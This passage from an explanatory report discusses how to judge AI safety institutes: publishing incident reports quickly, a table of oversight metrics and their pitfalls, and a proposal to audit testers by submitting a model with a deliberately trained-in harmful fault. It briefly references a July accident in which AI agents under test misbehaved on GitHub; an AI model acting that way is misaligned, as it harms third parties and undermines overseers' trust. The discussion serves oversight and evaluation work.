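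Reports of accidents should come out fastest, because other testers may be making the same mistake. UK AISI set a good example by publishing within a week, after it had warned GitHub, the software platform its agents had used. Irregular waited for the relevant customers to comment before it published its own account, which was considerate to them but delayed lessons that other testers could have used. Irregular now recommends that organisations agree in advance how to share transcripts after an incident, which would avoid negotiating confidentiality terms during an emergency.

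### How to tell whether an oversight body works

| Measure | What it can indicate | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tests run | Whether the body keeps up with new models | An easy test counts as much as a hard one |
| Flaws fixed | Whether companies act on findings | The company may have found the flaw itself |
| Decisions changed | Whether oversight affects what companies do | Most such decisions are private, and a safe model needs no change |
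| Reports published | How much the public can learn | Secret work does not count, and one study can become three reports |

UK AISI reports on the first of these in some detail. Its account of the July accident gives the number of runs, how many involved each of the two models at fault, and how many went wrong, so readers can judge how common the problem was. Some of the evidence about repairs comes from documents that companies publish with their models. Outsiders will find it much harder to establish which decisions the institute has changed, because they usually cannot tell what a company would have done without the institute's advice.

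The number of reports an institute publishes can be a misleading measure of its work. Suppose one institute publishes twelve reports in a year, nine of them after the models' release, and companies repair two flaws as a result. Another publishes four reports, but it examines all four models before release, companies repair nine flaws, and one developer postpones a launch. Judged by report count, the first institute would be three times as productive.

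The US centre has the same problem. Since the reported halt in June 2026, the number of its public reports has been a poor guide to how much testing its staff do.

Counts of flaws are also hard to interpret. An institute may find twice as many as last year because its testing has improved or because the models have become worse. A count of zero could mean that the models are safe or that the tests are poor.

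A legislature would learn more by asking what share of major models the institute examined before release, how many days its findings took to reach the agencies that needed them, and how often testers confirmed that a repair worked. The American response to Mythos was poor on the second measure, even though the NSA had early access. The institute should also publish a list of serious problems that emerged after it had tested a model and explain why it missed them.

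The most direct check would be to give the institute a model with a known fault. A developer could train a harmful behaviour into a copy of an older model and submit it alongside a genuine one. The testers would have their usual time and access, and would not know which model had the fault. The exercise would take weeks of scarce staff time, so an institute might do it only once a year, but it would measure whether the institute can find a danger known to be there.
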